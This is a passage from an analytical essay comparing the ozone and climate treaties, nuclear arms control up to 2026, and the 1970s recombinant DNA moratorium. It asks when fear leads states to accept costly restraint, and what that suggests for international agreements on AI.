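| Kyoto, with the other members | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto's cuts, made by the United States alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

The second row shows that the United States would have gained more than it lost by cutting CFCs even if no other country had cut them. The EPA expected more than five million Americans to die of skin cancer by 2165 if nobody controlled CFCs. America used so much of the chemicals that its cuts alone would have noticeably slowed the damage. Without controls, the ozone layer would have been 15.7 percent thinner by 2050. American action alone would have reduced that loss to 10.4 percent, and the treaty would have reduced it to 1.9 percent.

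If the United States had acted alone, growing use of ozone-depleting chemicals in other countries would still have destroyed 49 percent of the ozone layer by 2100, instead of 50 percent. Acting alone would mainly have delayed the damage, but that delay would have been worth about 65 times what it cost.

So the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma. It resembled the very frightened state in Roussel and colleagues' model, which pauses even while its rival races, except that restraint was worthwhile here partly because it cost so little. A rival's potential gains were also limited. European companies might win customers from DuPont, but nobody could use a lead in refrigerants to threaten the United States.

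Kyoto's costs were about 15 times higher than Montreal's, and its benefits to the United States were about 300 times lower. On these figures, Kyoto would have been a bad bargain for the United States even if it had cost only $21 billion. Nordhaus and Boyer put the worldwide damage from climate change at about $4 trillion, but they expected Kyoto to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. A government could therefore take climate change very seriously and still think the treaty would do little about it. Kyoto set no limits for China, India or other developing countries, and its members promised only to return to slightly below their 1990 emissions.

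The gap is less reliable than it looks. The EPA used a fairly low discount rate for ozone, the rate at which analysts mark down future benefits, and a low rate would make the benefits of cutting greenhouse gases much larger too. Kyoto's cost to the United States was also very uncertain, with Nordhaus and Boyer's estimates running from $91 billion, if countries could trade emission permits worldwide, to $852 billion without effective trading. But even the lowest estimate was more than seven times the expected benefit.

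### Did governments act on these figures?

In *Ozone Histories of Convenience* (2012), a guest post on Roger Pielke Jr.'s blog, the sociologist Reiner Grundmann denies that cost-benefit analysis drove the American decision. He says a coalition of atmospheric scientists and officials from the EPA, NASA and the State Department pushed the treaty through against long resistance from the White House. Chance also helped, as American producers wanted their European competitors to face the same rules and German Greens had recently entered parliament.

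There is good evidence for part of each account. Sunstein quotes a senior participant who called a 1987 study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers a major break in the argument within the Reagan administration. The study found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than controls would cost. But in November 1986, American negotiators had already proposed cutting CFCs in stages by up to 90 percent. The study may have helped settle the dispute over the American position, but it cannot have been the source of that position.

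Benedick put more weight on science and on the willingness to act before the science was settled. During the talks, computer models predicted no global loss of ozone for at least twenty years at existing emissions. The few measurements of ultraviolet light at ground level showed a decrease, and most scientists regarded the Antarctic hole as an anomaly that might have natural causes. The treaty therefore required governments to bear immediate costs because of a danger that was still theoretical, and it set up expert panels so that governments could revise the cuts as they learned more. This shows that governments don't always wait for proof before acting on a danger that experts dispute, though in this case the precaution cost them very little.

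Daniel Magraw, in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"* (2008), objects to the Kyoto half of the comparison. Magraw worked in the US government from 1992 to 2001 and says that no commonly accepted cost-benefit analysis had much influence on its policy towards Kyoto. When one of his staff asked President George W. Bush why he would not sign up to Kyoto, Bush replied that it wouldn't be cool. Magraw blames the US position on a Congress hostile to regulation, a Bush administration hostile to international law and close to the oil industry, and bitter partisanship.

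Some of these reasons are about cost. An administration with friends in the oil industry would know that the industry stood to lose money, even without an estimate of the national cost. Sunstein claims only that politicians had a rough sense of what Kyoto would cost, and there is strong evidence for that. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries. Magraw's testimony is a good reason to doubt that anyone consulted the figures in the table, but not to doubt that expected losses shaped the decision.

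### Keeping other countries in

Many countries had less to gain from protecting the ozone layer than the United States did. Skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin. Early in the negotiations, an Indian diplomat told Benedick that ozone depletion was a rich man's problem and needed a rich man's solution. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had produced more than 90 percent of the world's CFCs.

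To address this objection, the treaty let developing countries increase their use of ozone-depleting chemicals up to a fixed level for ten years before they had to cut it. A fund, initially of $400 million, also helped them switch to substitutes.

The Montreal Protocol also made staying out expensive. Members agreed not to buy the controlled chemicals from nonmembers, and to discourage exports to them of the technology for making CFCs. Four years after the treaty took effect, members were to start banning imports from nonmembers of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. Within five years, they would decide whether to extend the ban to goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them.

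These rules would matter little to a country that made refrigerators if only a few small states had joined. Once the United States, Europe and Japan were members, that country would lose most of its foreign customers by staying out. Each new member therefore gave the remaining countries another reason to join, which made membership something like a coordination game.

The restrictions protected members too. DuPont had warned that without broad participation, production would move to countries that had not signed. Producers had much less reason to move if members refused to buy what those countries made. The threat was also credible, because keeping the goods out protected members' own industries. Sunstein took many of his figures from the work of the economist Scott Barrett, who gives more weight to enforcement and this kind of relocation than Sunstein does.

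It is hard to say how much the trade restrictions achieved by themselves, since the fund and cheaper substitutes arrived at about the same time. But the restrictions could give governments that were not very worried about ozone a reason to join, which fear could not. That is also why trade measures come up in discussions of how to hold an AI agreement together.

### From Kyoto to Paris

The first climate treaty, the Framework Convention of 1992, set no numerical limits on emissions because the United States resisted them. The Kyoto Protocol added limits in 1997, but only for industrialised countries, which were to cut their combined emissions to about 5 percent below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. The protocol had no trade penalties for countries that broke their promises or stayed out.

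Several of the Kyoto Protocol's targets required little effort. Russia promised not to exceed its 1990 emissions, but its economy had shrunk so much that by 1997 it was emitting only 70 percent of that amount. It stood to make a lot of money by selling the permits it did not need. Germany's emissions had already fallen by 10 percent because East German industry collapsed after reunification. These countries gave up almost nothing for reductions that had already happened for other reasons, so their support for Kyoto is poor evidence of what fear can achieve.

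Under the Kyoto Protocol, the United States would have had to make by far the largest real cuts in emissions. President Bill Clinton's administration signed the treaty in 1998 but never asked the Senate to ratify it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Some countries that ratified it struggled to make their cuts. Canada's target was 6 percent below its 1990 level, but by 2003 its emissions were 24 percent above that level, and it later withdrew.

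The Paris Agreement of 2015 instead lets each country choose its own target and sets no penalty for missing it. Almost every country joined, including the United States, China and India, but only because each government could decide how much it would give up. President Donald Trump took the United States out in 2020, Joe Biden took it back in the following year, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026. The agreement remains in force, but it did not constrain the world's largest economy once a new president thought the sacrifice too large.

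Some governments have gone further. In December 2025, European Union negotiators agreed on a legally binding target to cut the bloc's emissions by 90 percent from the 1990 level by 2040. Cheap renewable energy is also beginning to replace fossil fuels, as substitutes replaced CFCs, but so far it has mostly met new energy demand without displacing much existing fossil fuel use.

### Is the harm too distant and too uneven?

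Apart from cost, climate agreements may also be weak because the worst harm from climate change is decades away and will hurt some countries much more than others. *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Orszag and Dinan, 2008) lists estimates of how 2.5°C of warming would affect national income in the largest emitters. India would lose 4.93 percent and Europe 2.83 percent, but the United States would lose only 0.45 percent and China 0.22 percent, and Russia would gain 0.65 percent.

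These estimates fit the politics fairly well. Europe, which is rich and expected serious harm, has done the most, while the United States, China and Russia expected much less. India is the exception. It expected the greatest damage but accepted no limits under Kyoto, probably because a poor country had so much growth to lose.

Like the harm from climate change, the harm from ozone loss was distant and uneven. The EPA counted deaths as far ahead as 2165, and countries with mostly dark-skinned populations had relatively little to fear from skin cancer. The ozone treaty could overcome these problems because compensating those countries was cheap, whereas compensation in a climate agreement is a large cost. Orszag and Dinan note that giving China enough emission permits to cover its expected growth would improve the bargain for China by making it worse for the United States.

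An agreement on another group of gases helps to show how much a treaty's success depends on the cost of compliance and how much on the kind of harm it addresses. Many manufacturers that gave up CFCs eventually switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage ozone but warm the climate strongly. In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali to phase down HFCs too. The harm from HFCs is just as distant and uneven as the harm from carbon dioxide, because both warm the climate. Yet 172 countries had ratified the Kigali Amendment by January 2026, including the United States, which did so in 2022 with the votes of more than twenty Republican senators.

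Kigali built on an existing treaty that governments trusted. It also promised a large benefit for its cost, since phasing down one group of gases could avoid up to half a degree of warming by the end of the century. Its success suggests that countries can agree on restraint even when the harm is distant and uneven, as long as restraint is cheap and clearly useful. When restraint is expensive, distant and uneven harm probably makes people less willing to pay for it.

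Orszag and Dinan also think that Sunstein's climate figures understate the fear of catastrophe. The estimates treat the chance of an extremely large loss as a much smaller, certain loss, and then divide it among countries. Governments that saw emission cuts as insurance might be willing to pay more for them. Magraw similarly argues that a major shift in ocean currents could damage every country so badly that it would make no sense to speak of winners and losers. But scientists cannot say what level of emissions would set off such a disaster, and governments have mostly not behaved as if they were about to reach it.

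### What fear changed

The evidence that alarm about ozone made governments and consumers act sooner is stronger than the evidence that it made them give up more. Consumers boycotted spray cans years before scientists discovered the ozone hole, when fear was almost the only reason to stop buying them. After the evidence of 1988, governments took less than three years to replace their plan to halve CFCs with a plan to eliminate them. By then, however, companies were also making rapid progress on substitutes.

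The Antarctic hole's effect on the negotiations is more disputed. Sunstein cites a study that credits the hole's discovery with transforming them, while Militello considers the effect negligible. Benedick's account falls between the two. He describes the hole as alarming but says that the case for the treaty did not yet rest on it.

Britain may be the most revealing case, because it had access to the same science as the United States. Its government led the opposition to controls when CFC exports were important to its trade. Fear of ozone loss was not enough to make Britain accept even a fairly modest loss of exports. It later supported controls, as the evidence grew stronger and its main producer began to expect profits from the replacements.

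Protecting the ozone layer never required a major government to give up a large part of its future wealth or military power. Even before anyone knew how cheap the substitutes would be, the EPA expected the treaty to cost the United States only $21 billion, with benefits 170 times as large. The ozone treaty therefore shows that people will act early on a frightening danger when they can afford to, but it doesn't show whether fear would lead them to give up a large gain.

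## What did fear of nuclear war persuade states to give up?

Nuclear arms control is a harder test of shared fear than the ozone treaty, because it requires states to limit their most destructive weapons. The results are mixed. The number of warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

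### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs, which no other country yet had. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to a new United Nations commission, told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005), but the plan had failed by the end of the year.

It grew out of a report by experts led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They proposed that a UN authority should control the raw materials for bombs and run every activity with a military use. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would gain too much if the arrangement broke down. The United States would hand over its bombs at the end of a long transition. According to an account by Los Alamos National Laboratory, the scheme relied on openness and cooperation,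 with no immediate punishment for countries that cheated.

According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Baruch made the terms much harsher. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and the Soviet Union could not use its UN veto to block the punishment. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States revealed anything comparable, so Washington could learn Soviet secrets and then back out.

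Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. All countries would destroy their atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect. Each would then punish its own violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Since only the United States had bombs, it would have had to disarm first and then trust the Soviet Union to comply.

Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, thought Baruch was asking too much. Wallace compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. In December 1946 the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect killed it.

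Both governments spoke of the danger in grave terms, and Gromyko's draft called violations a crime against humanity, but it is less clear that the people in charge were very frightened. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years and rarely looked more than a decade ahead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb. Joseph Stalin does not appear to have feared either the bomb's effects or an arms race, although Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

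Greater fear might not have saved the plan. American planners wanted the bomb because their shrinking army could not defend Europe against a Soviet invasion. The Soviet Union had reason to worry that inspectors would find its atomic facilities and that American bombers would then destroy them. Inspections thorough enough to reassure one side would have endangered the other. Restraint would have exposed both states to very large harm (R in the earlier condition). Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the talks faced so many obstacles that better diplomacy would probably not have rescued them.

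Fear of an atomic war even led some people to favour starting one. Several American generals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had an atomic bomb. Someone who heard the philosopher Bertrand Russell speak recalled that he made the same argument, though he was close to being a pacifist.

The UN commission dissolved in 1952, and a much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957, as Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) recounts. The arms race was well under way by then, with the number of bombs rising from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

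### Cuba and the agreements of 1963

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy ordered the navy to stop further weapons from arriving. Kennedy later put the odds of war between one in three and even, according to his aide Theodore Sorensen. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

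During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took about half a day to reach Kennedy. In June 1963 the two governments therefore agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. The hotline required neither side to give up anything, which is also the appeal of a channel for AI incidents between the United States and China.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 required states to give up a little more, banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. People feared fallout as well as the arms race, because radioactive strontium from the tests was turning up in children's teeth. Kennedy had wanted to ban underground tests too, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year.

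American military leaders accepted the treaty on condition that underground testing continued vigorously. The United States and the Soviet Union both carried out more tests after 1963 than before. Underground testing let them stop the harmful practice and keep most of its benefits, as substitute chemicals later did for refrigerator makers. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain have kept to the treaty ever since. France and China refused to sign, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

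### A larger sacrifice for everyone else

In 1963 Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was meant to prevent this. The five countries that had already tested a nuclear weapon could keep their arsenals, and promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member agreed never to acquire nuclear weapons, and received access to civilian nuclear technology.

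The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without bombs gave up a weapon that could have made them almost impossible to invade. Many were still better off if their neighbours gave it up too. Such neighbours face a trust dilemma, which international inspectors ease by showing each state that the others are keeping their word. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

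### Limits on missiles and on defences

By the early 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. This made additional weapons much less useful. Suppose a state needs 200 surviving warheads to deter its rival, and expects half of its 2,000 to survive an attack. Another 100 would raise the number of survivors from 1,000 to 1,050, so the state would lose almost no security by giving them up.

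The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, produced two agreements in 1972. One froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, so the United States and the Soviet Union fitted more warheads to their missiles and their arsenals grew. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, acknowledges that the SALT treaties did not fully succeed in reducing arsenals, but credits them with preparing the way for later cuts.

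The other agreement was the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each country only two small sites for shooting down incoming missiles, and later only one. The reasoning was that a state with a good defence might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through. Leaving their own people undefended was a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because the defences of the time worked badly. The United States shut down its only permitted site in 1976.

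### What Reagan and Gorbachev were afraid of

Ronald Reagan began his presidency with a large military build-up, but he hated the idea of nuclear war. In October 1983 he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him greatly depressed. Soon afterwards he learned that some Soviet officials seriously expected an American attack. At their first summit, in November 1985, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. After the Chernobyl reactor accident in April 1986, Gorbachev told Soviet television viewers that the accident had shown again what an abyss a nuclear war would open.

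There is good evidence that Reagan and Gorbachev meant it. In Reykjavik in October 1986, they discussed eliminating all nuclear weapons, which alarmed their own advisers and allies. In December 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles, more than twice the 846 that the United States destroyed, and Gorbachev accepted the kind of foreign inspections that Stalin had refused.

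But Gorbachev had other reasons to sign. The Soviet economy was struggling, and American missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet targets within minutes. The treaty removed that threat and left both superpowers with thousands of longer-range weapons.

Fear also blocked a bigger agreement. Reagan had started a programme to build a shield against missiles, partly because he did not want American lives to depend on the threat of retaliation. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev insisted on confining this research to the laboratory, Reagan refused, and the talks collapsed. Both men dreaded nuclear war, but Reagan thought the shield would protect against one, while Gorbachev thought it would make one more likely.

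### Did they give up anything that mattered?

A sceptic could say that this history shows very little restraint. The superpowers kept enough weapons to destroy each other many times over. They gave up polluting tests, surplus launchers, defences that barely worked and one class of missile. Many countries without nuclear weapons, such as West Germany, Japan and South Korea, had American promises to defend them, which were better than a small arsenal of their own. The United States also pressured South Korea into cancelling its purchase of a French plant that could have produced plutonium for a bomb.

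The sceptic is mostly right about the superpowers but less so about other states. Sweden worked towards a bomb for about two decades before giving up in the 1960s. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Both were real programmes, and Maas was right to warn that people tend to assume an abandoned weapon was never worth having.

Shared fear was only part of the explanation. Swedish opponents argued that a bomb would make their country a target, but cost and the likelihood of American help also influenced Sweden's decision. South Africa disarmed as the Cold War ended and Cuban troops left Angola, which reduced its need for a deterrent. Ukraine never fully controlled the Soviet weapons on its territory, but it gave them up in the 1990s in return for compensation and security assurances. Russia gave one of those assurances, then invaded Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022.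 Other governments may now place a higher value on nuclear weapons as a result.

### The nuclear taboo

The best evidence for restraint may be that nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain this. The United States did not use them against North Vietnam or Iraq, though neither could have retaliated in kind. It also held back in Korea, where its forces came close to disaster in 1950. She argues that using the bomb gradually came to seem morally unacceptable. Some officials resented this, including the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, who complained in 1953 that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to go.

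Critics give more weight to self-interest. T. V. Paul argues in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that leaders worried about their reputations and about setting a precedent. A government that used a small bomb to win a minor war would make it easier for others to use one later, perhaps against that government's own cities. This is close to the shared-danger explanation, because each government protects itself by keeping a rule that protects everyone. States may also have given up little military advantage. Scientists who studied the question for the Pentagon in 1967 concluded that tactical nuclear weapons would help little in Vietnam and could hurt American forces if the other side obtained them.

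Experiments on public opinion also suggest that the taboo is weaker than it looks. In *Atomic Aversion*, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2013) asked Americans how they would destroy a terrorist laboratory working on a nuclear bomb. When a nuclear strike and a conventional one were equally likely to succeed, only about a fifth preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed, about half did. Presidents making real decisions may be more cautious than members of the public answering a survey, but many people seem to give up their objection to using nuclear weapons once the expected gain is large enough.

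### How the treaties ended

Several of the agreements lasted for decades before one side decided that they no longer served its interests.

| Agreement | What members gave up | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Still holds |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Nuclear weapons, for all but five members | Still holds for most; North Korea left |
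| SALT I, 1972 | Additional missile launchers | Succeeded by SALT II, whose limits the United States dropped in 1986 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Nationwide missile defence | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles of 500 to 5,500 km | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed long-range warheads above 1,550 | Expired in February 2026 |

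President George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty to build missile defences against smaller hostile states such as North Korea. He also argued that Russia was no longer an enemy, so the balance of terror behind the treaty was outdated. By then, the United States feared nuclear war with Russia less and had more to gain from the defences it had given up under the treaty.

The INF Treaty ended mainly because restraint had come to look one-sided to the United States. Washington accused Russia of deploying a missile that the treaty banned, which Russia denied. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles in large numbers. The treaty ended even though Americans had no obvious new reason to be less afraid of nuclear war.

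Russia stopped allowing inspections under New START well before the treaty expired, but promised to respect its limits. When the treaty expired, the United States and Russia had no agreed limit on their long-range weapons for the first time in decades. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Six months after the expiry, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. By then no talks were taking place.

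Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026) that Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva blamed the failure to extend the treaty on an American wish to use spare nuclear capacity. The charge is self-serving, but the temptation is real, because a country can add warheads to existing missiles fairly quickly. DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026) quotes a Kremlin spokesman saying in late September that talks should have started "yesterday".

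China is the main reason that the old bargain no longer satisfies Washington. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 600 warheads, with more in production. China refuses to join three-way reductions with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is still much smaller than theirs. According to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026), the American government has been pressing for a more modest step, reciprocal visits to nuclear sites.

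On 19 November 2026 the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). President Donald Trump said of nuclear weapons, "It's not an easy thing to do – give them up." Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, dismissed the pledge as a recycled version of the one Reagan and Gorbachev made 41 years earlier. Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty two years after making their pledge.

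### Why nuclear testing has not resumed

The ban on testing has lasted better than most of these treaties, although it never became binding law. The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, including those underground, but it cannot take effect until 44 listed states ratify it. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Even so, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, only North Korea has exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in September 2017.

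This informal moratorium is under strain. The United States has accused Russia and China of very small secret tests, including one in China in 2020. *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the available seismic data are inconclusive and that nobody has independently confirmed the accusations. In October 2025 Trump ordered American testing to start again "on an equal basis". The energy secretary quickly denied any such plan, and by late September 2026 the United States had not carried out a nuclear test. That month it set off a conventional explosion underground in Nevada to get better at detecting small nuclear tests, according to the agency in charge of its stockpile (NNSA, 2026).

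The United States, at least, has shown this restraint largely because it gives up little by not testing. It carried out more than half of the world's 2,000 or so nuclear explosions and already has the results. Experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) expected other countries to follow if it resumed full tests, which would give them a chance to catch up. A rule against testing therefore helps the United States keep its lead in knowledge.

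### Did the fear fade, or did the gain grow?

NATO governments have armed Ukraine but have avoided fighting Russia directly, partly because they still fear nuclear war. However, that fear no longer persuades them to limit their arsenals.

Some officials may also think a nuclear war need not be a disaster for everyone. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), American planning is moving toward this view. A government that expects to keep a nuclear war small has less reason to fear one and more use for weapons that might help it win. The complacency that Rendall and colleagues describe may also contribute.

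Even so, the clearest changes are in what states give up through restraint. Missile defence became more attractive, Russia appeared to be cheating, and a third power that had signed none of the missile treaties began to catch up. The danger of nuclear war gave Washington and Moscow a reason to limit their weapons together, but their agreements did not protect them from a country that hadn't signed.

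### How AI differs

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and finds AI the hardest to restrain on every one. The table gives his ratings for nuclear weapons and AI.

| Dimension | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | High, military | Extreme, military and economic |
| Civilian and military uses | Partly separable | Inseparable |
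| Verification | Inspectors can observe materials | Software is unobservable |
| Cost to reputation | High | Low; leadership brings prestige |
| Barriers to entry | Very high | Low |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | None |
| Time to respond | Decades | Years |
| Economic and military motives | Military only | Both push the same way |

The most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI is in the benefits that restraint would give up. A country without nuclear weapons can still have hospitals, factories and even nuclear power stations, because inspectors can check that it does not enrich its uranium to weapons grade. The same AI model may help to design both a drug and a weapon, so a limit on its military use could also reduce a country's income. Zaidi and Dafoe add that additional nuclear weapons are much less valuable once a state can retaliate after any attack, whereas AI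 has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful. The superpowers may therefore never regard any AI capability as surplus, as they did the missiles they gave up.

Some of Dasdan's other ratings make AI look too hard to control or nuclear weapons too easy. He calls AI's barriers to entry low but puts the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. He also concedes that the specialised chips used to train such models are easier to detect than software, though he expects more efficient methods to make them a less reliable guide. He treats conventional weapons as a substitute for the bomb, but the planners of 1946 wanted the bomb because they lacked conventional forces. The decades he allows for nuclear arms control run from 1942 to 1968, and by 1968 five countries had the bomb. Three of his eight dimensions (strategic value, inseparable uses and combined motives)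 also largely count the same fact, that AI is useful for almost everything.

None of the eight reflects how convincing the danger is, and the nuclear danger was much easier to demonstrate than the danger from AI. Anyone who doubted what an atomic bomb could do could look at photographs of Hiroshima. Governments could also count missile silos from satellites and detect large tests from the other side of the world. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the risk of an AI accident is subtler and more theoretical, and that AI may not cause visible harm before governments have to decide how to control it. Even after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, the first attempt at nuclear control failed, and the United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on any limits until after they had nearly gone to war over Cuba.

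## Has fear held back technologies that promised large gains?

The danger from AI is harder to demonstrate than the danger from nuclear weapons, so a closer comparison is with technologies that people held back while the dangers were still speculative. The best-known example comes from biology, where the promised gains were also large.

### The pause on gene splicing

By the early 1970s, biologists could cut DNA from different species and join the pieces. They hoped bacteria carrying this recombinant DNA would produce human insulin and other medicines. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), Mertz described the plan at a summer course in 1971, and the alarmed instructor urged Berg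 to stop it.

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* recounts that Berg saw no real danger at first, but held off on the experiment because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe. The researchers shared the danger, since they might have been the first to fall ill.

Other laboratories continued related work. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, July 1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other was linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The letter's eleven signatories admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that their colleagues might have to abandon worthwhile research.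 Many biologists protested, but Berg later wrote that everyone observed the moratorium.

The halt lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and voted to replace it with rules that were stricter for experiments that seemed more dangerous. James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the halt, now wanted to end it without such rules. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months.

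The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, issued guidelines in June 1976. Scientists doing the most hazardous experiments it allowed had to work in a laboratory with airlocks and shower before leaving. Some work also required bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory.

The NIH then relaxed the guidelines in steps, which Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, sets out in detail.

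| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 1979 | Many experiments exempt; weaker precautions for others |
| January 1980 | Weaker precautions for many experiments with K-12, the *E. coli* strain used in about 80 percent of studies |
| November 1980 | Precautions lowered again |
| July 1981 | Nearly all K-12 work exempt |
| April 1982 | Further easing, but the rules stay compulsory for institutions with NIH money |

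By 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter and helped organise Asilomar, was proposing to make the rules voluntary. Berg and Singer reported in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that most recombinant DNA experiments were by then unregulated and that good high schools taught them. In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004), Berg reported that hundreds of millions of experiments had been done without a documented hazard to public health.

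LeRoy Walters, who served on the committee that oversaw the guidelines, estimates in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the episode delayed the research by two or three years at most. The scientists expected to get nearly all of the benefits eventually, which made the pause much easier to accept than a permanent ban.

### The race for insulin

The moratorium held while hardly anyone was close to having a product to sell, but that soon changed. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, four months after the two inventors it named, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had signed the letter. Boyer helped found Genentech in 1976, and several groups were soon racing to clone the insulin gene.

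Yi describes how the race affected compliance with the rules. Early in 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, used a carrier for the rat insulin gene that the NIH had not yet certified. The laboratory discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the bacteria before eventually destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". A rival group linked to the company Biogen had to do its work in a high-security laboratory in Britain.

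Genentech, which won the race to make insulin in bacteria, legally avoided the strictest precautions by assembling an insulin gene from chemicals. Taking the gene from human cells would have risked copying an unknown virus along with it. Bacteria carrying the artificial gene were making insulin by September 1978. The rules pushed Genentech towards a safer method but did not slow the race much.

These breaches were small, and the NIH could effectively discourage them by cutting off a scientist's funding. It did so to Martin Cline, who tried gene therapy on two patients in 1980 without permission. Even so, Donald Fredrickson, the agency's director, recalled in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the voluntary promises made at Asilomar were already weakening by the spring of 1976, a little over a year after the conference. Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach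 would work for later disputes, partly because so many of them involved economic self-interest.

### A treaty without inspectors

At the end of the Asilomar conference, a spokesman for the Russian delegates said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. By then, his government was setting up a secret programme to make germ weapons using gene splicing.

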